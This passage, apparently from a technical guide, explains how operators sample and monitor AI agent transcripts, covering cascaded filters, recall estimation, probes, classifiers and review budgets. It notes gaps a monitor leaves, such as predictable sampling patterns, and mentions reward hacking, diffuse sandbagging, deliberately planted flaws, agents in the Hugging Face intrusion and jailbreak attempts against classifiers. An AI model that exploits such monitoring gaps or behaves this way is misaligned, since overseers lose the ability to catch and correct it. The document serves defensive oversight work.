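Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but examined only individual tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who connect their own software to the company's models. Anthropic drew 998,481 of these calls at random and had Claude rate each one for risk and autonomy. The calls covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic had to judge each in isolation and could not reconstruct how they combined into longer behaviour. Sampling by call also gave extra weight to agents that take many steps, such as those that edit files repeatedly. Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared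 to be irreversible, but the share of sessions that contain an irreversible action could be quite different.

Sampling individual actions can work very well when each bad action is recognisable by itself. Suppose an agent takes 20 harmful actions in one session. A monitor that reads 5% of all actions at 80% recall has a 56% chance of catching at least one of them. If it reads 5% of sessions instead, at the same recall, it has a 4% chance, because all 20 actions are in one session that it will probably not read. Sampling sessions is better when recognising a bad action depends on context. For example, if copying files is a problem only because the user forbade it an hour earlier, a monitor that sees one copy command without that instruction has almost no chance of recognising the problem.

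At every level, larger sampling units give reviewers more context for each decision, but the same amount of reading covers fewer accounts or projects. A fraudster who spreads a scheme over many harmless-looking sessions may be recognisable only from the whole account. When an agent divides a job among subagents, a reviewer may need to see the whole project. A sensible rule is to sample the smallest unit in which a reviewer could recognise the harm, and to use different units for different harms if necessary. Operators can't always choose the unit. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to group the separate requests from customers' own software into sessions.

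### When bad events come in clusters

Bad events often come in groups, from the same account, task or faulty instruction, and this breaks the assumption of independence in two places.

It affects the sample if the operator picks whole groups. Sessions from one project resemble each other, so the twentieth session from the same project adds less information than the first session from a new one. Stevenson describes a standard correction, the design effect:

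D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of units taken from each group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike units in the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than units from different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of reviews by D gives the number of independent reviews that would be equally informative. In Stevenson's example, researchers visit 75 households in each village to see if people still use a donated stove. With a ρ of 0.2, D is 15.8.

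If the 60,000 clean reviews came from 3,000 projects, with 20 sessions from each, and ρ is again 0.2, then D is 4.8 and the reviews give about as much information as 12,500 independent ones. The upper bound on the rate rises from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 3,300. In the worst case, where all sessions in a project are alike, the operator effectively has 3,000 observations, and the bound is 1 in 800. The value of ρ for AI agents will vary with the behaviour, and an operator has to estimate it from cases already found.

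Researchers can also estimate the effect of grouping from the data. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests models on 40 scenarios, each in two versions. To calculate the margin of error, it draws 40 scenarios at random, with repeats allowed, 10,000 times, always keeping the two versions of a scenario together. The spread of the results then reflects how much the scenarios differ. This method doesn't work when the sample contains no bad cases, because every redrawn sample will also contain none.

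Clusters also affect recall, even when sessions are picked one by one. A monitor that misses one of 700 nearly identical sessions will probably miss the others. Suppose a monitor has 80% recall because it always recognises four of five equally common kinds of bad behaviour and never recognises the fifth. If there are 74 bad sessions, all of the same kind, which could be any of the five, a 5% sampling rate gives a 78% chance of catching at least one, not the 95% from the formula. That chance can never pass 80%, however many bad sessions there are or however many the monitor reads. A second monitor that works differently would help more than a larger sample. The near-certainty calculated for the 700 agents at Hugging Face holds only if the monitor could recognise what they were doing.

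Samples also go out of date. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users change their behaviour in response to an AI system, and that the data the system receives can shift after release. A clean sample from March therefore describes only the system's use in that month, and the operator needs a new one after the model, tools or customers change.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

The formulas also require that a bad session has the same chance of review as any other. Picking every twentieth session gives a rate of 5%, but if an automated job always starts 20 sessions in the same order, reviewers would see the same step each time and the other 19 would have no chance of review. Reviewing only on certain days, or only the first sessions after a release, creates similar gaps.

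A fixed sampling pattern is worse when someone has a reason to avoid review, because anyone who learns the pattern can predict which sessions will go unread. The operator should therefore select sessions with a random number generator, preferably after they have ended, and keep the selections from the people and agents under review. It should also record each draw so that an outside auditor can check that nobody replaced an awkward transcript with an easier one. Unpredictable checks may also deter some misuse, but the formulas do not assume this.

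If the operator samples some kinds of traffic at higher rates than others, it must know each rate so that it can weight the transcripts it reviews. A transcript from traffic sampled at 25% stands for four transcripts, and one from traffic sampled at 0.2% stands for 500. Without these weights, the heavily sampled traffic would dominate any estimate for all traffic.

### Random audits of human understanding

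In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (October 2026) propose applying random sampling to the people who direct AI agents. They are concerned that AI now writes most of the new code at the leading laboratories, and that the staff who approve it may no longer understand it. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. The staff may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. If the staff fail, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including internal use, until they have fixed the problem.

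The unit here is the contribution, a piece of work that has one purpose and a person or team accountable for it, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. A single code change would be too small a unit, because someone could explain it and still not know what the whole contribution was for.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if staff would fail on 25% of all contributions, 17 random audits per quarter have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. This uses the formula from the start of the section, with the failure rate in place of sr and the number of audits in place of k, and 1 − 0.75^17 is just over 99%. For the same chance, auditors would need 44 audits at a failure rate of 10% and 90 at 5%.

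The calculation assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Failures could easily cluster in one overworked team, and 17 audits might miss that team. The calculation also assumes that an audit always exposes a lack of understanding. This assumption matters less than the other two, because if auditors recognised only 80% of such cases, the chance would fall to about 98%, and reaching 99% again would take 21 audits.

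To keep the sample random, auditors must carry out any randomly assigned audit, although they may normally drop a case after preparing it, for instance because the risk seems low. Staff aren't told about an audit while the auditors prepare, and then get too little notice of the meeting to fix the problem by studying. Bodkin and colleagues want only some of the audits to be random, with the auditors choosing the rest by importance or warning signs, so a laboratory would need more than 17 audits in total to reach the 99%.

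Seventeen audits are enough to detect a large-scale breakdown of understanding in a laboratory, which is the threat Bodkin and colleagues mainly have in mind, but too few to show that a laboratory that passes has a low failure rate. Even if all 17 audits pass, the 95% upper bound on the share of contributions that would fail is about 16%. No laboratory has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading standards as immature and propose a pilot in which failures would not have binding consequences.

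## Directing close review without losing sight of the rest

A random sample gives every session the same chance of review, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. If they have a quick way to tell which sessions are more likely to be bad, they can read those first and catch far more problems with the same effort. But a quick method will miss some problems, and reviewers who read only the sessions it flags will never learn which ones. They therefore need to read some of the other sessions too.

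### What a cheap filter buys

Close review is expensive, so it makes sense to use a cascade, a chain of monitors in which a cheap one reads a great deal and passes a selection to costlier ones. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the workload in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how fast its AI readers could work, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The bill was roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript if the cost of searching the agents' message board is included. At that price, reading 10,000 transcripts would cost about $3 million.

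The same reasoning applies to routine review, although it costs much less than a forensic investigation. Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 transcripts. A filter flags 10,000 of them, and close review finds that 300 of those are bad. If the filter costs a hundredth of a cent per transcript and close review costs 10 cents, the operator spends $1,100 in total. Reviewing every transcript closely would cost $100,000.

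A filter helps more when it concentrates the bad cases more strongly. In this example, 3% of the flagged transcripts are bad. Many useful signals are much weaker. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, even when the users don't realise it. Conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain a problem. If such conversations made up 10% of the traffic, they would contain only about 18% of the problems. Reviewers who started with these conversations would find problems about twice as fast, but they would miss most of the problems if they read nothing else.

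Each stage of a cascade reviews only the cases that the previous stage flagged, so it cannot recover bad cases that were missed earlier. The recall of the whole cascade is therefore the recall of the first stage multiplied by the recall of each later stage on the cases that reach it. Three stages with 90% recall each will catch about 73% of the bad cases. False positives shrink in the same way, so an operator should normally set the first stage to flag generously and let the later stages remove the false alarms.

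### Reading what the filter passed

An operator who reviews only flagged transcripts can calculate what share of the flags are right, but not how many bad transcripts the filter missed. Using the reviewers' verdicts to train the next version of the filter can perpetuate this problem, because that version learns only about the kinds of bad behaviour that the old one already flagged.

A filter that works well can also stop working when the traffic changes. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) gives an example from 2021, when researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept. The pattern did not hold on a different dataset.

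The remedy is to send a random sample of the unflagged transcripts for close review as well. The invented operator has 990,000 of them. Suppose it reviews a random 5%, which is 49,500, and finds six bad ones. Each transcript in the sample stands for 20, so the estimate is that the filter missed 6 × 20 = 120 bad cases. Together with the 300 it caught, that makes 420, and

estimated recall of the filter = 300 / (300 + 120) = 71%

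This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six cases. The usual 95% range for the average behind a count of six is 2.2 to 13.1. Multiplying by 20 gives between 44 and 261 missed cases, so the filter's recall is between about 53% and 87%. The range would be wider if several of the six came from the same account or project.

The operator has closely read 59,500 transcripts, or about 6% of the total. A flagged transcript was almost 250 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one. The random sample took 83% of the reading effort and produced only 2% of the bad cases, but a smaller sample would have made the estimate of the filter's recall much less precise. If the operator had read only 1% of the unflagged transcripts and found one bad case, it would have estimated 100 missed cases and a recall of 75%, with a 95% range from 35% to 99%.

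The filter also makes the estimate more precise. If the operator had no filter and read 59,500 transcripts at random from the whole million, it would find about 25 of the 420 bad ones instead of 306. Its estimate of the total number of bad transcripts would have a standard error (a measure of how far estimates typically fall from the truth) of about 82, compared with 48 in the combined design. To reduce the standard error to 48 by random reading alone, the operator would have to read about 156,000 transcripts.

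If the random sample contained no bad cases, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 60 missed cases (3 × 20) and a lower bound of about 83% on the filter's recall.

The six bad transcripts also show what the filter fails to recognise. The operator can search the other unflagged transcripts for similar cases and retrain the filter on them. The operator then needs a new random sample to measure the retrained filter, because a filter will do well on the examples it learned from.

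### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI had reason to want such a sample because, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it acknowledged in March 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure how much its monitor missed in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. The system for internal traffic that OpenAI described in October 2026 has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

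Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it produces each token, and a probe is a small classifier that checks them for a particular pattern. The LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough?* describes OpenAI's probes as inspecting the activations at every token. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations, so nothing has to read the transcript again. They also don't rely on what the agent writes.

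Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) supports the use of probes at this stage. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating on the task). It built probes that can detect this signal in real time and at scale. However, Henry, who also builds probes, cautions that his detect the presence of a concept, not an intention. An agent fixing a security hole and an agent exploiting one may both have the concept of an exploit active, so something other than the probe has to examine the context to tell them apart.

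Layer 1 is an AI model that reviews the cases the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. OpenAI can use the random sample to estimate how much the probes miss, by the same calculation as in the example above. Reviewing the sample can also catch some of the missed cases directly, though usually only when the behaviour recurs in many sessions.

Layer 2 is an investigative agent. It can work through a case in many steps, following up one finding with another search, so it can settle questions that a single reading leaves open. This takes much more computing per case and is practical only because the earlier layers have removed most of the traffic.

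Layer 3 is an automated investigation that draws on further records. Some incidents can be understood only by comparing several sources. For example, matching credentials helped link OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack.

A case that reaches the last step, human response, has passed several checks but can still be a false alarm. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide to a related service for customers' agents, says that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish that anyone broke a rule. The guide also warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

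The random 5% measures only the probes. If the Layer 1 reviewer wrongly clears a case, the case goes no further, whichever stream it came from. To measure the reviewer, an operator would have to send Layer 2 a random sample of the cases the reviewer cleared. Every later handover would need a similar sample.

This is hardest at the end of the chain, where people read the transcripts. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated steps reduce about 100,000 flagged transcripts a week to about 50 that people read. If people used ten of those 50 reads on a random sample of the flags the automated steps had dismissed, finding no serious case in a week would prove almost nothing. Even after a year with no serious case in 520 such reads, the 95% upper bound on serious cases would be about 0.6% of the dismissed flags, or nearly 600 a week. Ten human reads a week can reveal a badly broken filter,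 but they are too few to show that a filter is good.

### Weighting a mixed sample

The calculation with 300 flagged and six unflagged cases is a simple example of stratified sampling. The operator divides the transcripts into groups, or strata, samples each at its own rate, and combines the results using weights. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method in 1952. If π (pi) is the probability that a given transcript receives close review, then

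estimated number of bad transcripts = the sum of 1/π over all the bad transcripts found

In the example, a flagged transcript is always reviewed, so its π is 1 and it counts once. An unflagged transcript has a π of 0.05, so it counts 20 times. The total is 300 × 1 + 6 × 20 = 420.

The method works because the weight exactly offsets the chance of being left out. A bad transcript with a π of 0.05 adds 20 to the total one time in 20 and nothing the other 19 times, so on average it adds 1. The same is true for any π above zero, so the estimate is right on average however uneven the sampling rates are. A poor filter makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

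When a transcript passes through several random draws, the probabilities multiply. Suppose an operator sends 5% of unflagged cases to a reviewer, and then 2% of the cases the reviewer clears to an investigating agent. An unflagged case that the reviewer would wrongly clear has a 0.1% chance of reaching the agent, so each one the agent finds represents 1,000 such cases.

An operator can often get a more precise estimate by using more than two strata. Most filters give each transcript a score, and unflagged transcripts just below the threshold are more suspicious than the rest. Suppose the 990,000 unflagged transcripts include 90,000 near misses with 90 bad cases among them, and 900,000 low-scoring transcripts with 30. The operator still reads 49,500 transcripts, but now samples 20% of the near misses and 3.5% of the others. It might find 18 bad cases in the first group and one in the second,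 for an estimate of 18 × 5 + 1 × 28.6, or about 119 missed cases. The standard error falls from 48 to about 34.

Those two rates are close to the split that gives the most precise measurement. A standard result in survey statistics is that, when bad cases are rare and all transcripts take equal effort to read, the sampling rate in each group should be proportional to the square root of the share of its transcripts that are bad. Near misses in the example are 30 times as likely to be bad as low-scoring transcripts, so the operator should sample them about five and a half times as heavily. A weak signal such as a user's worsening mood, which doubles the chance of a problem, justifies sampling only 1.4 times as heavily. An operator who mainly wants to catch bad cases would concentrate more on the suspicious groups. In either case, the operator has to estimate the shares from earlier reviews.

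Lowering the threshold so that the filter also flags the near misses raises its recall from 71% to 93% (390 of 420), but increases the number of flagged transcripts from 10,000 to 100,000. The stratified sample lets the operator estimate the gain in recall before committing to review the additional transcripts.

Very large weights make an estimate unstable. If reviewers had found two bad cases instead of one among the low-scoring transcripts, the estimate would have risen by 29. In traffic sampled at 0.02%, the lowest rate Anthropic reported for its internal monitoring, a single bad case would add 5,000. An operator who sees such a jump should collect more data from that group before concluding that the problem has grown.

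The method fails altogether when π is zero. Anthropic's monitoring once missed subagents entirely, and no weight could have corrected for that, because a transcript that can never be sampled adds nothing to the total. The estimate would have covered only the monitored traffic. Cases that reviewers pick on a hunch also need care, because their chance of selection is unknown. The simplest solution is to remove them from the pool before drawing the random sample and count each one once.

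### Letting the findings guide the next sample

A fixed filter requires someone to know roughly what bad behaviour looks like. Alternatively, reviewers can use the results of each round to choose where to look next. OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) takes this approach. It combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most valuable for evaluating a model's safety.

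An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A logistic classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from examples, adds up the results, and converts the sum z into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This takes so little computing that an operator can score millions of conversations. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, is much better at judging conversations but uses far more computing on each one.

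In a recursive scheme, the reasoning model first judges a small batch of conversations. The operator trains the classifier on those verdicts, uses it to score the remaining conversations, and draws the next batch mostly from those with high scores. The reasoning model judges that batch, the operator retrains the classifier on all the verdicts so far, and the process repeats.

Suppose a problem occurs in 1 conversation in 2,000, and the reasoning model finds five cases in a first random batch of 10,000. If the classifier trained on this batch can raise the share of bad cases to 1 in 50 among the conversations it selects, the next 1,000 it selects will contain about 20 more cases, while a random batch of 1,000 would usually contain none.

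This kind of loop tends to find more of what it has already found. If all five of the first cases involve bad medical advice, the classifier will learn to score medical conversations highly and may never give a high score to a problem that wasn't in the first batch. Choosing part of every batch at random gives reviewers a chance to find such problems.

How the operator draws each batch also determines whether the results can be used to estimate how common a problem is. If the operator takes only the highest-scoring conversations, the share of bad cases in the batch doesn't indicate their share in all conversations. The operator can weight the results as before if the draw is random, with a higher but known probability for high scores and some chance for every conversation. A plain random sample of real conversations may be enough for a simple estimate of frequency, and OpenAI notes that such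 evidence is less vulnerable to models behaving differently because they are being tested.

### When the close reviewer is wrong

All these estimates treat the close reviewer's verdict as the truth, but the reviewer also makes mistakes. METR, for example, delegated much of its Hugging Face analysis to AI agents it considered often unreliable. A random sample judged by a fallible reviewer may still measure a filter's recall, depending on the kind of mistakes the reviewer makes.

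Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of the bad cases it reads, in both the flagged and the random stream. The 300 cases it found among the flagged transcripts then represent 375 real ones, and the estimate of 120 cases missed by the filter should be 150. The total rises from 420 to 525, but the filter's recall is still 71% because both numbers grew by the same factor. If the reviewer's recall stays the same over time, a doubling in the number of cases it finds still indicates a doubling in the real number, apart from chance.

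The whole system's recall is lower than the filter's. The filter flags 71% of the 525 bad cases and the reviewer recognizes 80% of those, so the operator identifies 300, or 57%.

False alarms do much more damage, even when they are equally common in both streams. If the reviewer wrongly marks one harmless transcript in 10,000 as bad, that produces about one false case among the 10,000 flagged transcripts, which hardly matters, but about five among the 49,500 random ones, each of which counts 20 times. Only about one of the six cases would then be real, so the filter would have missed about 21 bad transcripts instead of 120, and its true recall would be about 93%.

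The next table shows what the same findings (300 flagged cases and six random ones) would mean with different kinds of reviewer. The figures are best estimates without margins of error.

| Reviewer's errors | Bad cases the filter flagged | Bad cases the filter missed | Total | Filter's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 120 | 420 | 71% |
| Overlooks 20% of bad cases in both streams | 375 | 150 | 525 | 71% |
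| Overlooks 10% in the flagged stream and 50% in the random stream | 333 | 240 | 573 | 58% |
| Wrongly condemns 1 in 10,000 harmless cases in both streams | 299 | 21 | 320 | 93% |

False alarms are fairly easy to correct, since only six transcripts from the random stream need rechecking. An operator should have a person, or several independent reviewers, check all six before multiplying by 20.

Overlooked cases are harder to deal with, and the assumption that they are equally common in both streams is probably too optimistic. The bad cases that a filter misses are likely to be subtler than those it flags, so the reviewer may miss more of them too. This makes the filter look better than it is, as in the table's third row. A reviewer who knows that a transcript was flagged may also read it more suspiciously. The operator can remove this second source of bias by mixing the two streams and hiding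 the flags until the reviewer has given a verdict.

Mixing the streams does not help with bad behaviour that both the filter and the reviewer fail to recognise. Even when such cases are in the random sample, the reviewer will pass them as harmless. If the filter missed only cases of this kind, the operator would find no missed cases in the sample and conclude that the filter's recall was close to perfect. It is therefore worth giving part of the random sample to a different kind of reviewer, such as a person or a model from another developer, and comparing the verdicts.

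## Choosing which domains to monitor

Random samples usually miss very rare harms, and a general filter may not have been trained on any examples of them. If such a harm would be very serious, as with biological weapons, the operator can build a separate monitor for the subject, train it on examples written for the purpose, and run it on all traffic.

Each domain-specific monitor takes a lot of work. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a hacking monitor for the company Reflection AI on more than a million labelled passages from about 52,000 conversations, and its accuracy was still rising when they ran out of data. They expect a monitor for biological weapons to need its own training data, policy and tests. Few operators can do this for every subject that worries them, so they have to choose which ones to monitor.

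### What earns a domain its own monitor

The strongest reason to monitor a domain is that harm there could be both severe and irreversible. An operator can wait for a later audit to find much reversible harm, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

The choice of domain also depends on whether a monitor can recognise the harmful activity from a transcript and how much legitimate work looks the same. Harm that is hard to recognise limits recall, and legitimate work that resembles it raises the false positive rate. Instructions for making nerve gas are easy to recognise, and few people have an honest reason to ask for them. Code that breaks into a server is also easy to recognise, but security staff routinely write it. A flaw that an agent plants on purpose is harder to recognise because it may look exactly like an ordinary mistake.

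When misuse is frequent in a domain, a dedicated monitor can prevent more harm, and a larger share of its flags will be correct. But a random sample can also find frequent misuse, while a rare attempt will probably go unnoticed unless a monitor checks everything. Frequency is therefore a good reason for a dedicated monitor only when sampling would be too slow.

Finally, a monitor adds the most protection where few other defences exist. Someone with instructions for a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, whereas someone with working attack code may need only an internet connection and a target that hasn't installed the latest updates.

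The table applies these criteria to four domains. The entries are rough judgements, and an operator should check them against its own traffic.

| Domain | Worst harm | Recognisable in a transcript? | Similar legitimate work | Attempts | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Mass death | Usually, if the request is explicit | Some medicine, vaccine and toxicology research | Very rare | Controls on materials, checks on DNA orders, the difficulty of the work |
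| Hacking | Failure of power, water or hospitals | The technique usually, the intent often not | A great deal of security work and programming | Common | Software updates, access controls, victims' own monitoring |
| Child safety | Lasting harm to a child | Sexual material usually, grooming less often | A little teaching, therapy and content moderation | Regular | Image matching, reports to police |
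| A developer's own research agents | Theft of a model, sabotaged safety research | Often not, if the agent's work contains a deliberate flaw | Almost all of the traffic | Few known serious cases | Sandboxes, limited permissions, code review |

Biological and chemical weapons are worth monitoring even though attempts are rare, because the harm could be so severe. Hacking is also worth monitoring because attempts are common and can do serious damage, even though the monitor will annoy many honest users.

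The law leaves operators less choice in child safety. US law, for example, requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. Software can match uploads against databases of known images, but a newly generated image isn't in any database, so the operator also needs a classifier. Grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust to abuse them, is harder to detect. Each message may look friendly, so the monitor needs to see the whole account.

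A domain can be defined by setting instead of subject, as with a developer's own agents. The developer controls all of this traffic and can read it without breaking a promise to a customer, so high coverage is easier to achieve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, and treats "diffuse sandbagging" (deliberately doing slightly worse work across many tasks) as a separate category. Such sandbagging may be visible only in statistics from many sessions. The domain should also include evaluations, since the Hugging Face intrusion began in evaluations that OpenAI did not monitor by default.

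Some companies also restrict AI research by outsiders. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's description of measures that make Claude less effective at helping users build frontier language models. Anthropic says it is concerned that recent models can speed up their own development, but it also notes that building competing models with Claude already breaks its terms of service. Safety and commercial reasons both support the restriction, so outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic chose this domain by the criteria above.

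### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Two papers from January 2026 describe domain monitors built for production, one for weapons and one for hacking. Both monitors start with probes that use little compute to read a model's activations, but they differ in how they handle suspicious cases and how much legitimate work they have to let through.

Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, which defined the domain in a written "constitution" that lists what to allow and what to block. An AI model generated training examples from this text, so Anthropic could change the domain by editing the text and retraining. But that version increased compute use by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that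 was built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses much less compute.

A probe scores every exchange while the model is still writing. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange as well. It sees the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless without it. The system then combines the two:

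final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

and refuses if the result is too high. In an earlier test, a probe and a classifier together did better than two classifiers, because their mistakes overlapped less.

Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic for a month, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much compute as Anthropic's own version of the previous generation.

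The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it is slightly higher than the false positive rate. At one query per session, the invented service with 10 million sessions a day would refuse 5,000 queries a day. That would be a heavy load for human reviewers, but automatic refusals don't need review, though a mistaken one leaves an honest user without an answer.

To test the system, Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get it to answer eight questions about weapons. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. One attack drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five questions, but none did so for all eight. Some attacks still succeed, though they take considerable effort.

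Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found serious weaknesses at a lower rate than in the previous generation, with one success in 198,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because at the old rate 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic had also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards between the two tests. The savings in computing are much better established than the gain in robustness.

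### Google DeepMind's hacking probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes, developed for Google's AI laboratory, that detect hacking requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings guided the probes that Google later put into its products. Unlike Anthropic's system, the paper's probes cover only what the user sends, not the model's answer.

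The probe the team selected calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so a short harmful passage still stands out in a prompt of a million tokens. This let the team train the probe on short prompts only. Training on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

Running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read the same requests. The next table compares the probe with one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to look for hacking.

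| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security requests wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks missed, across five sets of attacks | 2% to 42% | 6% to 21% |

The language model was better on ordinary requests and had a narrower range of misses, but it wrongly flagged about twice as many harmless security requests. Probes are therefore not the only monitors that have trouble with security work. Kramár and colleagues also tried a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower overall error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error are wide.

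All these rates depend on the probe's threshold. To set it, the team weighted errors on ordinary requests at 50, missed attacks at 5, and errors on harmless security requests at 2. This meant accepting more false alarms for security professionals to reduce them for everyone else.

To see why that can be sensible, suppose a service receives a million short requests, including 10,000 from honest security staff. At the rates in the table, the probe wrongly flags about 670 of the security requests and about 6,900 of the ordinary ones. A security request is almost ten times as likely to cause a false alarm, but ordinary requests account for nine in ten false alarms because there are so many more of them.

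Anthropic's 0.05% and Google DeepMind's 0.7% are not directly comparable. Anthropic measured refusals on all its traffic, after two stages of checking, while Google DeepMind measured the errors of a single probe on a set of coding prompts. The problems they were trying to solve also differed in difficulty.

### Why hacking is harder to separate

Kramár and colleagues point out that hacking requests closely resemble common and valuable requests from defenders, and somewhat resemble the even more common requests for coding help. For example, a programmer who asks why a password check fails may want to fix it or bypass it.

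Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four classes. It prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, and permits benign ones, such as debugging. Between them are high-risk uses, including tests that break into a system to find its weaknesses, and low-risk uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Whether high-risk work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, so two identical requests can differ in legitimacy if only one sender has the system owner's consent.

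More training data can't fully solve this problem, because the transcript may not contain the deciding fact. The operator needs outside information, such as verification of the user's employer or the owner's permission. Until it has better controls of this kind, Anthropic blocks the high-risk class for everyone who uses Fable 5. It also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, but reports that the model has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

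Newer probes have improved on the results from January. Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. On a harder test set, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages and wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations. The general-purpose model Kimi K3, calibrated in the same way, detected 72.7% of the passages. Some attacks still got past the probe. An AI model labelled the test passages, and the test excluded any on which the model's reasoning led to conflicting answers, so these results include few of the most ambiguous cases.

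Biology can be just as hard to separate if the operator draws the boundary widely enough. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give someone real help developing a weapon. Legitimate research can involve the same dangerous materials. Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom.

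When the classifier blocks a biology question sent to Fable 5, the question goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut the number of rerouted questions by about 85% in its tests. People asking about their lab results or studying biology benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional drug development.

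According to The Hacker News (2026), safeguards switched users from Fable 5 to a weaker model in under 5% of sessions at launch. This figure covers all the protected subjects and includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on false alarms. It is still far above the 0.05% in the earlier weapons system. A company can more easily tolerate such a rate when users still get an answer after a false alarm, even if it is a weaker one.

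### Dividing a review budget

Once the operator has chosen its domains, it has to divide its close reviews among them. Suppose it can afford 600 reviews a week for three domains, A, B and C. Without any reviews, they would cause expected weekly losses of 100, 30 and 10 units. All the numbers here are invented. If *n* reviews in a domain avert the share 1 − exp(−*an*) of its loss *L*, then

loss averted = L × (1 − exp(−an))

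The criteria from the start of the section determine *L* and *a*. *L* is larger when harm is severe, attempts are common and other defences are weak. *a* is the rate at which reviews reduce the loss, and is larger when bad cases are easy to recognise and few harmless ones resemble them. Each review averts less loss than the one before. Suppose *a* is 0.002 in domain A, where bad cases are hard to find, and 0.01 in domains B and C. The first 100 reviews in a domain then avert 18% of the loss in A and 63% in B or C.

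The next review in a domain averts about

marginal benefit = L × a × exp(−an)

The first review has a benefit of 0.2 units in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in C, so the operator should start with B, even though A has the largest loss. After about 40 reviews, the benefit of another review in B has fallen to 0.2, the same as a first review in A, and the operator should start reviewing A as well. The operator should start reviewing C only after A and B have received about 456 reviews in total.

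In the best plan, the marginal benefit is the same in every domain that gets any reviews. If it weren't, moving a review from the lower one to the higher one would avert more loss. Writing λ (lambda) for this common value and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(La / λ) / a

With λ at about 0.081, the three numbers add up to 600.

| Plan | Reviews in A | Reviews in B | Reviews in C | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
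| Equal marginal benefit | 449 | 130 | 21 | 83 |
| Everything on the worst domain | 600 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Equal split | 200 | 200 | 200 | 68 |

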